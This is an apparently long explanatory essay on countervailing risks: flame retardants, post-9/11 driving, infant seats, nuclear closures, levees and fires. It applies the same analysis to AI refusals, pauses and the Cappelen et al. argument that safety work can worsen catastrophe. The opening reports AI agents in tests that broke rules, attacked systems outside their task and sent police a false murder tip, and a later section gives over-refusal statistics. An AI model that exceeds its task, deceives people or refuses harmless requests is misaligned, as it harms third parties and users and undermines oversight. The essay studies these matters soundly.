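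Some agents had faulty instructions that made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules, much as in OpenAI's tests. Others broke the rules even though they had what they needed. AISI is now adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and testers will have to justify internet access each time.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases that it considered less serious. The Insider, citing Bloomberg, reported in *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* that a Claude model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder and that agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic then restricted some of its models' internet access during testing. The US government told AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents and repair the damage.

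### Whether the tests were worth the harm

AISI argues that its tests are meant to find this kind of behaviour before release. These cases did fairly little harm and led to better monitoring and training. A developer that never tested its models for hacking might have learned what they could do only after millions of people had access to them.

This is a good argument for testing, but a weaker one for testing with poor isolation. Suppose a test has a 1 in 20 chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise do £100 million of damage. The test is then worth £5 million, so a developer should run it even if it does £200,000 of damage on average. But if £50,000 spent on isolation would prevent most of that damage without hiding the fault, the developer should spend it, even though the test would be worth running without it.

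However, isolation may hide some faults, because a model might behave differently on the real internet. AISI wants to keep its tests realistic for that reason. Testers could try to get some of that realism from copies of real websites, or from organisations that, unlike Hugging Face, have agreed to take part.

The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was also never meant for release, so testing it did not keep a dangerous product from the public. OpenAI found in later experiments that the safeguards missing from the test, which were the instructions and software around its public products, could make agents over a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside their task. The same models might therefore have attacked far less often in ordinary use, in which case releasing them would have been less dangerous and the tests prevented less harm.

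Somebody also has to notice what a test finds. Anthropic did not discover its earliest incident for about seven months, and it started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed its own. METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether a developer's planned fixes address the causes. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done. Anthropic's own records contained some of that information, but nobody read it until July.

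## Risks moved to other hazards, other people or later years

A safeguard can work as intended and still increase a different risk. In the 1970s, American manufacturers treated children's pyjamas with a flame retardant called Tris to meet fire-safety rules. As Rascoff and Revesz recount in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, Tris protected children from burns but raised their risk of certain cancers. Cancer was a countervailing risk, a danger that people create or increase by trying to reduce another, called the target risk.

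### Graham and Wiener's four kinds

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, American specialists in risk regulation, classified these side effects in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) by whether the new danger is of the same kind as the old one and whether it threatens the same people.

| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset: after a ban on cyclamates, sweeteners suspected of causing cancer, people switched to saccharin, which came under the same suspicion | Risk transfer: a heavier car protects its occupants but endangers people in other cars |
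| **Another kind of harm** | Risk substitution: Tris protected children from fire but exposed them to cancer | Risk transformation: cleaning up a toxic waste site protects its neighbours from cancer, but workers may die in accidents |

(Their "risk offset" is narrower than "offset" as used so far, which covers side effects of any kind.)

The classification helps explain why regulators miss these risks. An agency that cleans up toxic waste isn't responsible for preventing building accidents, and the workers may have no say in its decisions. Esty, reviewing the book in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, considers this kind of neglect the most powerful explanation the book gives for regulatory mistakes.

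The examples need checking. Wiener (1998) lists such cases in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* to show how common the problem is, but he doesn't vouch for each one and says that some of the claims are "no doubt exaggerated". A worker at a waste site might otherwise have had another dangerous job, so only the difference in risk between the two jobs counts. The American government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, because the way it caused tumours in rats didn't seem to apply to people.

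### Driving instead of flying

Many Americans avoided flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some of them drove instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with those in earlier years and estimated that the switch to driving had caused 353 additional deaths, more than the roughly 250 on the four hijacked aircraft. He later put the total for the first twelve months after the attacks at about 1,500.

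The estimate depends heavily on how many deaths would have been expected otherwise. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan used the trend from the first eight months of 2001 and estimated 1,018 extra deaths for the same three months, almost three times Gigerenzer's figure.

*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* objects that Gigerenzer's method couldn't test his explanation. National totals show that people flew less and drove more and that road deaths rose, but they don't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) partly answered this in *9/11, Act II* by comparing regions. The rise in deaths varied widely between regions, and differences in how much driving had increased best explained that variation. This makes the explanation more likely, although the evidence still consists of totals for whole regions.

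Fear led people to avoid flying, but airport security can have a similar effect. Garrick Blalock and colleagues estimated that stricter baggage screening cut passenger numbers by about 6%, and that the extra driving led to more than a hundred road deaths in the last three months of 2002. Those deaths could still be worth accepting if the screening prevented an attack, but nobody can observe whether it did.

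### Child seats on aircraft

In the United States, children under two can fly on an adult's lap. The NTSB traces the practice to the 1920s and says that regulators originally exempted infants because aircraft seats couldn't restrain them properly. If regulators required a child seat for every infant, many parents would need to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is more dangerous.

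Newman, Johnston and Grossman, in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, calculated how many families would have to switch from flying to driving for a rule requiring child seats on planes to do more harm than good. They estimated that the seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in air crashes, according to HealthDay. The University of Washington's *Proposal to require child restraint seats in airlines could cause more deaths* (2003) reports their conclusion that the rule would probably cause a small net increase in deaths and injuries unless fewer than 5% to 10% of families switched. Even if nobody switched, an extra cost of $200 per round trip would come to $1.28 billion for each life saved, which implies one life saved in every 6.4 million trips.

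The Federal Aviation Administration's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) reaches a stronger conclusion, estimating that the rule would add 72 transport deaths over ten years and 115 over fifteen. The agency agrees that an infant is safer in a child seat and encourages parents to use one. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Restraint use on aircraft* still recommends making child restraints compulsory, and HealthDay reports that neither the Academy nor the NTSB accepted the argument about driving.

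These figures are all calculated, because the rule never took effect and nobody could count the families who switched to driving. Airlines could also keep more families flying by charging little for an infant's seat. But the rule's possible benefit is so small that even a few extra car journeys could cancel it, so the case against the rule doesn't depend on a precise estimate.

### Nuclear closures after Fukushima

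After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating and fossil fuels replaced them. Electricity prices rose, especially in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that the higher prices led people to use less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather.

Neidell and colleagues estimated that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did. They put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They said that if their results held for the whole country, the deaths from higher prices would probably pass that total within four years. The abstract of a revised version, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi's *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, still reports the deaths in cold weather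 but leaves out this comparison.

Leaving it out seems right, because closing the other reactors couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The deaths from higher prices should instead be compared with the deaths the closures prevented. The paper's figures imply that higher prices caused about 340 deaths a year, so on deaths alone the closures would be justified only if they prevented an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every four years. Such accidents seem far rarer than that, since Japan had run nuclear power stations for more than forty years before 2011. Preventing a much larger accident, such as one that forced people to leave Tokyo, could justify the closures even if such accidents were rarer. A short closure to check earthquake defences is also easier to justify than a long one.

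Most of the deaths from the Fukushima accident were caused by the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. In Germany, where the government sped up nuclear closures after the accident, Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 deaths a year, mostly through air pollution from coal plants. Both estimates depend on models of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running, but both suggest that closing them increased deaths.

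### Heavier cars

In a crash between two cars, the people in the heavier one are usually safer because their car slows down less abruptly. Some of the risk they avoid moves to the people in the other car. Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer found that, for a car of a given weight, being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds (450 kg) heavier raised the risk of a death by 40% to 50%. Michelle White estimated in 2004 that for each fatal crash that occupants of large vehicles avoid, there are at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people.

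Some of the difference between vehicles comes from design rather than weight. Sport utility vehicles and pickup trucks often ride higher and have stiffer frames, and they may attract different drivers. Researchers can adjust for some of this using crash records, but they can't assign cars to people at random.

Each buyer has a reason to choose a heavier car, whatever everyone else drives. If they all do so, much of the advantage disappears, and pedestrians and cyclists face more danger. The heavier car will still count as an improvement under a safety rating that covers only its occupants.

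One of the best-known arguments about countervailing risk is Graham's claim in *Risk vs. Risk* that American fuel-economy rules led manufacturers to make smaller cars, in which more people died. In 1992, a federal court criticised the road-safety regulator for not taking this danger seriously enough. But lighter cars also do less damage to others. In 2017, Antonio Bento and colleagues examined how the rules affected the weight of all vehicles and concluded that the rules had reduced deaths on balance.

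### Levees and forest fires

Preventing small accidents can leave people more exposed to large ones. A levee, a bank that keeps a river off its flood plain, may stop every ordinary flood for decades. Because the land then seems safe, people build on it, and the rare flood that overtops the levee does much more damage.

Suppose a river floods a town slightly in one year out of ten, doing £5 million of damage, and severely in one year out of a hundred, doing £50 million. The town's expected loss per year is:

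**(1/10 × £5 million) + (1/100 × £50 million) = £1 million**

A new levee stops all the small floods but none of the severe ones, which cuts the expected loss to £500,000 a year. If people then build until the property at risk is worth four times as much, a severe flood will cost £200 million and the expected loss will rise to £2 million a year. Judged by flood damage alone, the levee has made the town worse off. Yet there is a 74% chance that the town will have no flood losses in the next thirty years, whereas small floods used to cost it about £15 million over a period that long. After thirty years without a loss, a town council that judged the levee by its record would probably want to extend it.

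The levee breaks even if the value of the buildings doubles, leaving aside what people gain from living there.

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government planned stronger levees. According to the planning scholar Raymond Burby, engineers expected 79% of the benefits to come from new building that the levees would make possible. Tens of thousands of homes went up on low ground in the following decades, and many of them flooded when the levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Building behind new levees also seems to be common elsewhere. Meng Ding and colleagues (2023) found that urban growth on American flood plains accelerated by 62% after levee construction, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. Some of that land may have attracted builders even without a levee, which could be why it got one.

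Putting out forest fires can increase the hazard itself. From 1935, the US Forest Service tried to put out every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported. In dry pine forests, frequent small fires used to clear the ground. Without them, dead wood and young trees built up, and later fires were hotter and harder to stop. The effect is much weaker in forests that naturally burn only once in a century or two, because a few decades of firefighting hardly change how much fuel they contain.

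Firefighters can put out fires in mild weather but often fail in hot, windy weather, so a larger share of the land that still burns does so when it is hot and windy. In simulations that Mark Kreider and colleagues published in 2024, this shift made fires more severe even without any build-up of fuel. Foresters can reduce both problems by deliberately burning small areas in mild weather, though these fires occasionally escape.

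### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that governments rely too much on preventing particular dangers in advance, which he called anticipation. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued for more resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harms that nobody foresaw. A farmer who spends all his savings on a flood wall has none left when a drought comes, whereas if he had kept the money he could have used it to deal with either.

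Wildavsky's argument assumes that people know little about future dangers. If a government can't predict which of a hundred possible disasters will happen, it will waste most of what it spends on preventing them individually. It may also stop people from learning what is dangerous, which they do partly by trial and error. A rule that allows nothing new until somebody proves it safe prevents some harm, but it also prevents the discovery of safer replacements for existing technologies. Wildavsky accepted prevention in advance for dangers that are likely and well understood.

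He also argued that wealth makes people safer. People with more money can afford better food, sturdier houses and medical care, which protect them from many dangers. Matthew Kahn found in 2005 that richer countries have about as many natural disasters as poorer ones but lose fewer lives in them. If wealth protects people, expensive safety rules can cause deaths by making people poorer. In 1999, Randall Lutter, John Morrall and W. Kip Viscusi estimated that every $15 million of regulatory cost leads to about one death. At that rate, a $300 million rule that saved ten lives would lead to about twenty deaths.

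That figure is less certain than the general link between wealth and health. Illness also makes people poor, and Wiener cites work showing that lasting and temporary changes in income have very different effects on health. He also distinguishes these deaths from countervailing risks, which are dangers that the rule itself creates. He counts the deaths as part of the rule's cost, because all public spending has this effect, including spending on opera houses. A regulator who counted both the $300 million and the twenty deaths would largely be counting the same loss twice.

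The most serious objection is that resilience is useless against a harm from which nobody recovers, such as human extinction. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, generally favours rules that adapt to experience, but considers existential risks, which might end all life or civilisation, the strongest case for acting in advance. He adds that precautions against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another, so the precautions also need checking. Resilience and anticipation therefore suit different dangers, and people may disagree about which kind they face.

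### When AI models refuse to help

Refusing requests is a common safety measure in AI, but it denies users help when the request is harmless. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues tested models with 250 safe questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program that has stopped responding. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Newer models usually do better, but there is still a trade-off, as with any alarm. In a 2024 comparison of many models, Justin Cui and colleagues found that those that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

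These tests measure how often models refuse, not how much harm the refusals do. Someone who can't get an answer about a program will probably rephrase the question, but a nurse who needs to know a lethal dose in order to avoid it may lose valuable time.

A refusal can also send people to a model with fewer safeguards. Evidence of how often this happens with AI is mostly anecdotal, but there is some evidence from other online restrictions. When American states required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, David Lang and colleagues found that searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest one that didn't rose by 48%. The study measured searches rather than visits, and getting around an age check is easier than replacing a leading AI model. Refusals should drive away the most users where a model with fewer safeguards is almost as good.

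Refusing requests mostly burdens honest users, while the benefit depends on what dishonest users do next. If one request in 10,000 comes from a criminal and a refusal costs each honest user £1 on average, refusing every request costs about £10,000 for each criminal turned away. That is worthwhile if turning away each criminal prevents £1 million of harm. But if 99 criminals out of 100 get the same help elsewhere, refusing prevents only £10,000 of harm per criminal on average, which roughly equals the cost.

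Developers can sometimes avoid choosing between these harms. In August 2025, OpenAI described training models to give as much safe help as possible instead of either complying or refusing. A model asked about a poison might explain how to treat poisoning but not how to make the poison. OpenAI reported that this made its models safer and more helpful on ambiguous requests, though the company was testing its own method.

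### Delay and what follows it

Delaying a useful system can also cause harm. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled the effect of delaying driverless cars. In most of their scenarios, fewer people died if the cars went on sale when they were 10% safer than human drivers than if sale of the cars was delayed until they were nearly perfect. Kalra and Groves didn't measure an actual delay, and their results could be wrong if early crashes turned the public against the technology.

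For more powerful AI, the possible losses are larger on both sides. About 60 million people die each year. If an AI system could prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it for a year would mean about 600,000 more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. If the system could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than 1 in 270. This calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for delay. No one has measured either the medical benefit or the reduction in risk, so each side can easily choose numbers that suit it.

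Some people also worry that progress would jump after a pause in AI development. In 2023, OpenAI argued that developing advanced AI sooner might make the transition more gradual, because less unused computing power would have built up. If chips became cheaper while nobody could train larger models, developers could scale up by several steps at once when the pause ended, leaving less time to learn from each one. Paul Christiano similarly argued, in his defence of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that holding back useful methods could lead to more abrupt change later.

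The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Suppose the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every eight months. After a five-year pause on large training runs, cheaper chips would let a developer with the same budget use four times as much computing. If researchers had also kept improving their methods, the combined effect would be equivalent to about 700 times as much computing. A pause that stopped only the largest runs could therefore lead to a much bigger jump than one that also slowed research. Chip makers might also invest less without large customers, which would make the jump smaller.

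Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, looked for other technologies that had caught up suddenly after a long pause and found no clear example. This is some evidence against a sudden jump in AI, but few technologies have paused while their main input kept getting cheaper. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to show what would happen after several years. The jump and the claim that developers would use the extra time to make AI safer are therefore both conjectures, though each has a plausible mechanism.

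### Resilience or restriction in AI policy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply an argument much like Wildavsky's to AI. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that try to limit who can build or use powerful models. They expect such limits to become harder to enforce as the cost of training falls. Limits would also concentrate AI in a few companies, so one flaw or stolen model could affect almost everyone.

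They would rather make society more resilient to harm from AI, whoever causes it. Their proposals include reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders use AI, for example to find weaknesses in software before criminals do. Much of this would be useful even if their expectations about AI were wrong.

Their critics doubt that society could always recover. If AI becomes too capable for people to control, as the AI Futures Project expects, people may never get the chance to apply what they learn from the failure. Resilience also works badly when attacks are much faster than defences. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months, during which a new virus could spread around the world.

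Narayanan and Kapoor reply that strict controls designed for superintelligent AI would do serious damage if AI turns out to be more ordinary. That risk is real, but it has to be weighed against the risk of controlling AI too loosely if it does become superintelligent. The two sides give very different probabilities for each mistake, and the evidence for these probabilities is much weaker than the evidence for the figures on heavy cars.

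Restriction and resilience can also work together. Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, suggested in 2025 that society should strengthen its defences in the period between a dangerous ability first appearing in the most advanced models and becoming cheap and widespread. Temporary limits could lengthen that period, but the extra time is useful only if defences improve during it. If a government restricted a model that could hack hospitals but did nothing to protect the hospitals, it would have gained little once a cheaper model could do the same.

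### Comparing whole portfolios of risk

These cases show why a measure should be judged by all its effects on risk, not just its effect on the danger it was meant to reduce. Wiener wants regulators to minimize overall risk, counting helpful side effects as well as harmful ones. He also wants them to look for "risk-superior" options that reduce several risks at once, such as putting children in the back seat, away from the air bag.

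A side effect doesn't always change which choice is best. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Paul Anderson and Wiener found that the cancer risk from toxic chemicals in fish was tiny compared with the benefit to the heart of eating fish instead of fattier food, so for most people the sensible choice was to eat the fish. According to another chapter, using less chlorine in drinking water would probably cause more harm from infections than it would prevent from cancer.

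No comparison can include every side effect, so Wiener suggests studying a side effect further only when the findings could improve the decision enough to justify the cost and delay. A side effect that could cancel at most 1% of a rule's benefit needs little study, unless there is a cheap way to avoid it.

The main objection to this approach is that companies can use countervailing risks to block rules they dislike, because such risks are easy to imagine and slow to disprove. In the 1990s, opponents of stricter American limits on smog argued that ozone near the ground protected people from skin cancer by blocking ultraviolet light. A court told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider this. Rascoff and Revesz report that the agency did so and proposed to keep its limits, because it judged the possible harm negligible compared with the benefits.

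Rascoff and Revesz argue that the method is also biased, because people who look for harmful side effects seldom look for good ones. American limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for example, were meant to clean the air but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. A regulator who counted only the harmful side effects would have underestimated the limits' benefits.

Many alleged trade-offs between risks may not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, reviewed numerous cases from environmental and health policy and concluded that only a small number were genuine. In many of the others, a safer alternative was available or the new danger never appeared. This result depends partly on what counts as a genuine trade-off, since a careless substitute harms people just as much when a better one was available.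 Even so, the review shows that a countervailing risk is often a reason to improve a measure rather than abandon it.

Nobody knows how common serious trade-offs are. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, thought that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk. Wiener, who helped create the method, is almost sure that risk regulation has done more good than harm.

The consistency that Steel asks of the precautionary principle is also the fairest protection against invented risks. A chemical company that claims a ban will push farmers towards a worse pesticide should name the pesticide and estimate how many farmers will switch and how much harm that will do. An AI company that opposes a restriction because users will go to a less careful rival should estimate how many would go and what they could do there that they can't do now.

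## The argument that AI safety measures make catastrophe worse

A levee can protect a town from many small floods but leave it with more to lose in a large one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that some work on making AI safe has a similar effect on a far larger scale, because it postpones the first serious failure until AI is more powerful. They present the argument as a puzzle because its conclusion seems very implausible, yet they found it surprisingly hard to refute. Anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to say which premise is false.

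### The doomed rock climber

Suppose you are certain that a climber will fall before she reaches the top. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks you for some chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from eventually falling. She may break a few bones if she falls now, but she will probably die if she falls from fifty feet. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that giving her the chalk would be irresponsible, even though chalk is a safety device.

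They then make the same argument about AI, using expectations instead of certainties wherever they can. In plain words, the premises are:

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than it would be without them.
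4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Premises 2 and 3 allow for exceptions. With spikes and pillows on the ground, the climber could survive a high fall and die in a low one, but the higher fall would still be worse on average. Premise 4 also has exceptions, such as keeping a promise even though doing so does slightly more harm than good, but it would be odd for the whole case for AI safety to depend on one of those.

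Premise 3 is plausible because developers tend to keep building more powerful systems for as long as the current ones work. Unlike risk compensation, it doesn't require anyone to become reckless. The climber gets higher with chalk even if she is as cautious as before.

### Which safety measures the argument covers

Cappelen and colleagues don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, labelling medicines in hospitals or locking the front door, because these measures don't help the hazard to grow. Locking a door, for example, doesn't make burglars more dangerous. Maintenance checklists for aircraft are a harder case, because they may have helped to make larger aircraft possible, and more people die when a larger aircraft crashes. Cappelen and colleagues say the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh those deaths, but they would worry more about a vehicle carrying millions of people. They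 leave open whether the argument applies to nuclear safety.

AI safety measures also differ in how much they help the hazard grow. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell and gives its developer a reason to build a bigger one. Stockpiling vaccines in case of an attack with an engineered virus probably does neither.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Cappelen and colleagues had overlooked the main proposal of people worried about AI, which is to pause or halt development. A permanent halt makes premise 3 false. A climber who stays on a ledge at four feet could still fall, but not from fifty feet. The objection limits the argument's conclusion but doesn't refute it. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow from their argument.

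A temporary pause is harder to classify. A climber who rests for ten minutes before continuing may get higher before falling, just as one who uses chalk may. Similarly, developers who use a pause to improve their safeguards may reach a higher level of power before the first failure, especially if chips become cheaper in the meantime. Whether that is bad depends on how much less likely the failure has become, which premise 1 leaves out.

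### If failure is not certain

Suppose the chance of a failure is *q*₀ without a safety measure and *q*₁ with it, and that a failure would do damage *D*₀ without the measure and *D*₁ with it. The measure backfires only if:

**q₁ × D₁ > q₀ × D₀**

For example, suppose a measure cuts the chance of failure from 80% to 50%, and a failure without it would do 100 units of damage. Expected damage without the measure is 80 units. If a failure of the later, more powerful system would do 150 units, expected damage with the measure is 75, so the measure reduces expected damage. If that failure would do 200 units, expected damage is 100, so the measure increases it. The measure breaks even if that failure would do 160 units.

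A safety measure backfires only if it increases the damage from failure by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of failure. A measure that cut the chance from 80% to 8% would backfire only if damage grew more than tenfold. When failure is certain with or without the measure, any increase in damage is enough. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain. Anyone who thinks humanity has even a modest chance of avoiding failure altogether has to compare the two factors for each measure, and the answer will differ from one measure to another.

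Whether failure is eventually certain depends on how the risk changes over time. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure every year, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 2%.

Even if the risk falls more slowly than that, the certainty of eventual failure can matter little. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of that 1% in the third and so on, failure is certain eventually, but the chance that it has happened doesn't pass 50% for about a million trillion trillion years.

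### Whether safety can outrun danger

Cappelen and colleagues call people who reject premise 1 optimists. They think most optimism about safety doesn't answer the argument, because fewer disasters mean a longer wait for the next one, and AI will be more powerful by then. To answer it, an optimist has to claim that safety will improve faster than danger increases. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this.

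Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, such as regulators, programmers and switches that cut the power. Cappelen and colleagues call them "bottlenecks" and think there is a practical limit to how reliable they can become.

Near-perfect safety is also much harder to achieve than fairly good safety, just as hitting the inner tenth of a dartboard's bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye at all. But a powerful system would do a lot of damage even if it acted almost at random.

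Cappelen and colleagues argue that the balance between AI and safety would fluctuate even if, as an optimist may hope, AI itself helps with safety and the two grow together. If Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both keep getting stronger, Luthor needs to be ahead only briefly, and the later that happens, the more damage he does.

The bottlenecks are the most important of these, because if they keep the yearly risk above some minimum, failure is certain in the long run. But a system can be more reliable than any one person in it if several people check the same work and don't all make the same mistakes. People could also reduce the total risk by running fewer dangerous systems.

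The dartboard analogy shows that high accuracy is difficult, but not how fast safety or danger will grow. Airliners became larger and faster over the twentieth century while fatal accidents per flight became much rarer. That example gives only limited support for optimism about AI, because airliners don't look for ways around their safety systems, and engineers had thousands of crashes to learn from.

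### Limiting the damage

Another reply accepts that AI will fail and tries to make the failure less harmful, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing a drug for someone whom an AI system is about to infect with a virus. But they doubt that mitigation could contain a very powerful system, because it runs into the same three problems. They say that throwing a rock into a pond is easy but cancelling the ripples would take extremely precise movements, and that death cannot be reversed.

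They also argue that mitigation can change when failures happen. If it postpones them, the failures will involve more powerful systems. Even if the average date stays the same, greater uncertainty about the date can raise expected damage. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years until the failure. A failure certain to happen in year 10 does 100 units of damage. A failure equally likely to happen in year 5 or year 15 does either 25 or 225 units, an average of 125.

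This result depends on damage continuing to accelerate. If damage could not exceed 100 units, perhaps because everyone would be dead by that point, the second case would average 62.5 units. Uncertainty about the date would then reduce expected damage instead of raising it.

A ceiling on damage also weakens the main argument. Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher can't make a fall any worse, and chalk at least gives her more time. In the earlier example, a ceiling of 150 would mean that a measure cutting the chance of failure from 80% to 50% could never backfire. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the argument would apply only below the fatal height. They doubt that AI has such a ceiling, since a powerful enough system could torture people forever instead of killing them.

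Even if there is a ceiling on harm, the argument still holds while AI is fairly weak. The death of all eight billion people alive now would be 800,000 times as bad as a failure that killed 10,000, not counting future generations. No safety measure is likely to reduce the chance of failure by that factor.

Some measures both prevent and mitigate. Cappelen and colleagues imagine fixing handles to the rock face, which would help the climber go higher but also give her something to grab if she fell. They concede that this could be a great idea, because she might be hurt less even though she fell from higher up. The same could be true of software that monitors an AI agent and can cut off its access once it starts to do damage.

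### From the first failure to the total harm

Unlike the climber's first fall, which ends her climb, an AI failure that killed 10,000 people would not necessarily end AI development. The harm done by the first failure may therefore be a poor guide to the total harm from AI failures.

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. You obviously should, even though the first attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, because the total will fall from 432,000 deaths to 430,000.

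They call people who reply this way "holists" and say that holists reject premise 3, but the example is a problem for premise 2. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, as premise 3 implies, and the world is still better for it.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that real cases lack these certainties. AI may never destroy humanity, since a superintelligent system might ignore us as we ignore ants. The destruction of the village might also lead the town to protect itself. And if safety measures attract more investment in AI, the final catastrophe could come sooner. Cappelen and colleagues admit that the net effect is complicated, which is a much weaker conclusion than their original one.

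Letting the village burn would reduce expected deaths if it had more than a 1 in 215 chance of preventing both later attacks (2,000 divided by 430,000). If there is no such link between the attacks, letting it burn achieves nothing.

Other holists say that a worse first failure would teach people more. A climber with a sore knee may learn nothing, but one with a broken ankle will reconsider how she climbs. Cappelen and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, if chalk makes one climb go worse, it makes every climb go worse. That would follow if the climbs didn't affect one another, but learning from one climb can affect the next. Their stronger reply is that organisations may apply the lessons too slowly to keep up with AI, and each further incident is another chance for catastrophe.

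Finally, some holists argue that the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, are large enough to outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues call this a gamble, because for every cure AI might discover, it might also create a virus. This worry seems reasonable, but premise 2 is also a claim about how well the world will go overall. If nobody can estimate that, premise 2 is as doubtful as the holists' reply.

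### Four ways to survive

A small accident could prevent a large one if it persuaded people to stop. Cappelen and Hawthorne develop this idea in a second paper, *AI Survival Stories*, written with the philosopher Simon Goldstein. The paper describes four ways in which humanity might survive AI for thousands of years. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research needed to make it so. If extremely powerful AI arrives, its goals may give it no reason to destroy us, or people may be able to detect and disable any system that would.

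They treat these as four layers of protection and calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 1 in 10,000. They think nobody is justified in assuming 90% for every layer, and that the true chance of destruction is probably at least 5%.

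The critics disagree about whether the method overestimates or underestimates the chance of destruction. According to the response by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, Leonard Dung argues that the method can give only an upper bound on that chance, because people may survive in a way that isn't on the list. For example, AI systems with good goals might restrain those with bad ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the point in principle but doubt that they have left out much. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no information about the layers should put the chance of destruction higher than it might first appear, because of how the layers are related.

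Svarc objects in *Defending Alignment* that conflict between AI and people need not end in destruction, since conflicts between countries usually don't. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that countries often deter one another because their power is comparable, but people may have no way to deter a much more powerful AI.

In the same model, safety research can backfire by making a ban less likely. Suppose each layer starts at 50%, and research raises the chance of successful oversight to 60%. The chance of destruction then falls from 6.25% to 5%. Some of this gain is lost if the research also prevents accidents that would have led to a ban, but destruction becomes more likely overall only if the chance of a ban falls from 50% to below 37.5%. A fall that large is possible if accidents are the main route to a ban.

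### Accidents as warnings

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI. Ten years later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the survivors might have banned AI research in time.

They infer that preventing accidents has a hidden downside, but they don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen. They propose "accident leveraging", which means using accidents that do happen to build support for a ban. An accident is more likely to have this effect if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if developers can't easily claim to have fixed the problem. However, very large accidents are less likely, and a large enough one would leave nobody to impose a ban.

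The historical evidence that accidents serve as warnings is mixed. Proponents cite the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937, which ended the development of airships, and the Three Mile Island accident, which set back nuclear power in the United States without injuring anyone. But aeroplanes were already replacing airships. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, yet neither cars nor the sources of air pollution have been banned. None of the successful warnings has lasted close to a thousand years. A warning can also lead people to ban the wrong thing. Japan's nuclear closures after Fukushima probably caused more deaths than they prevented.

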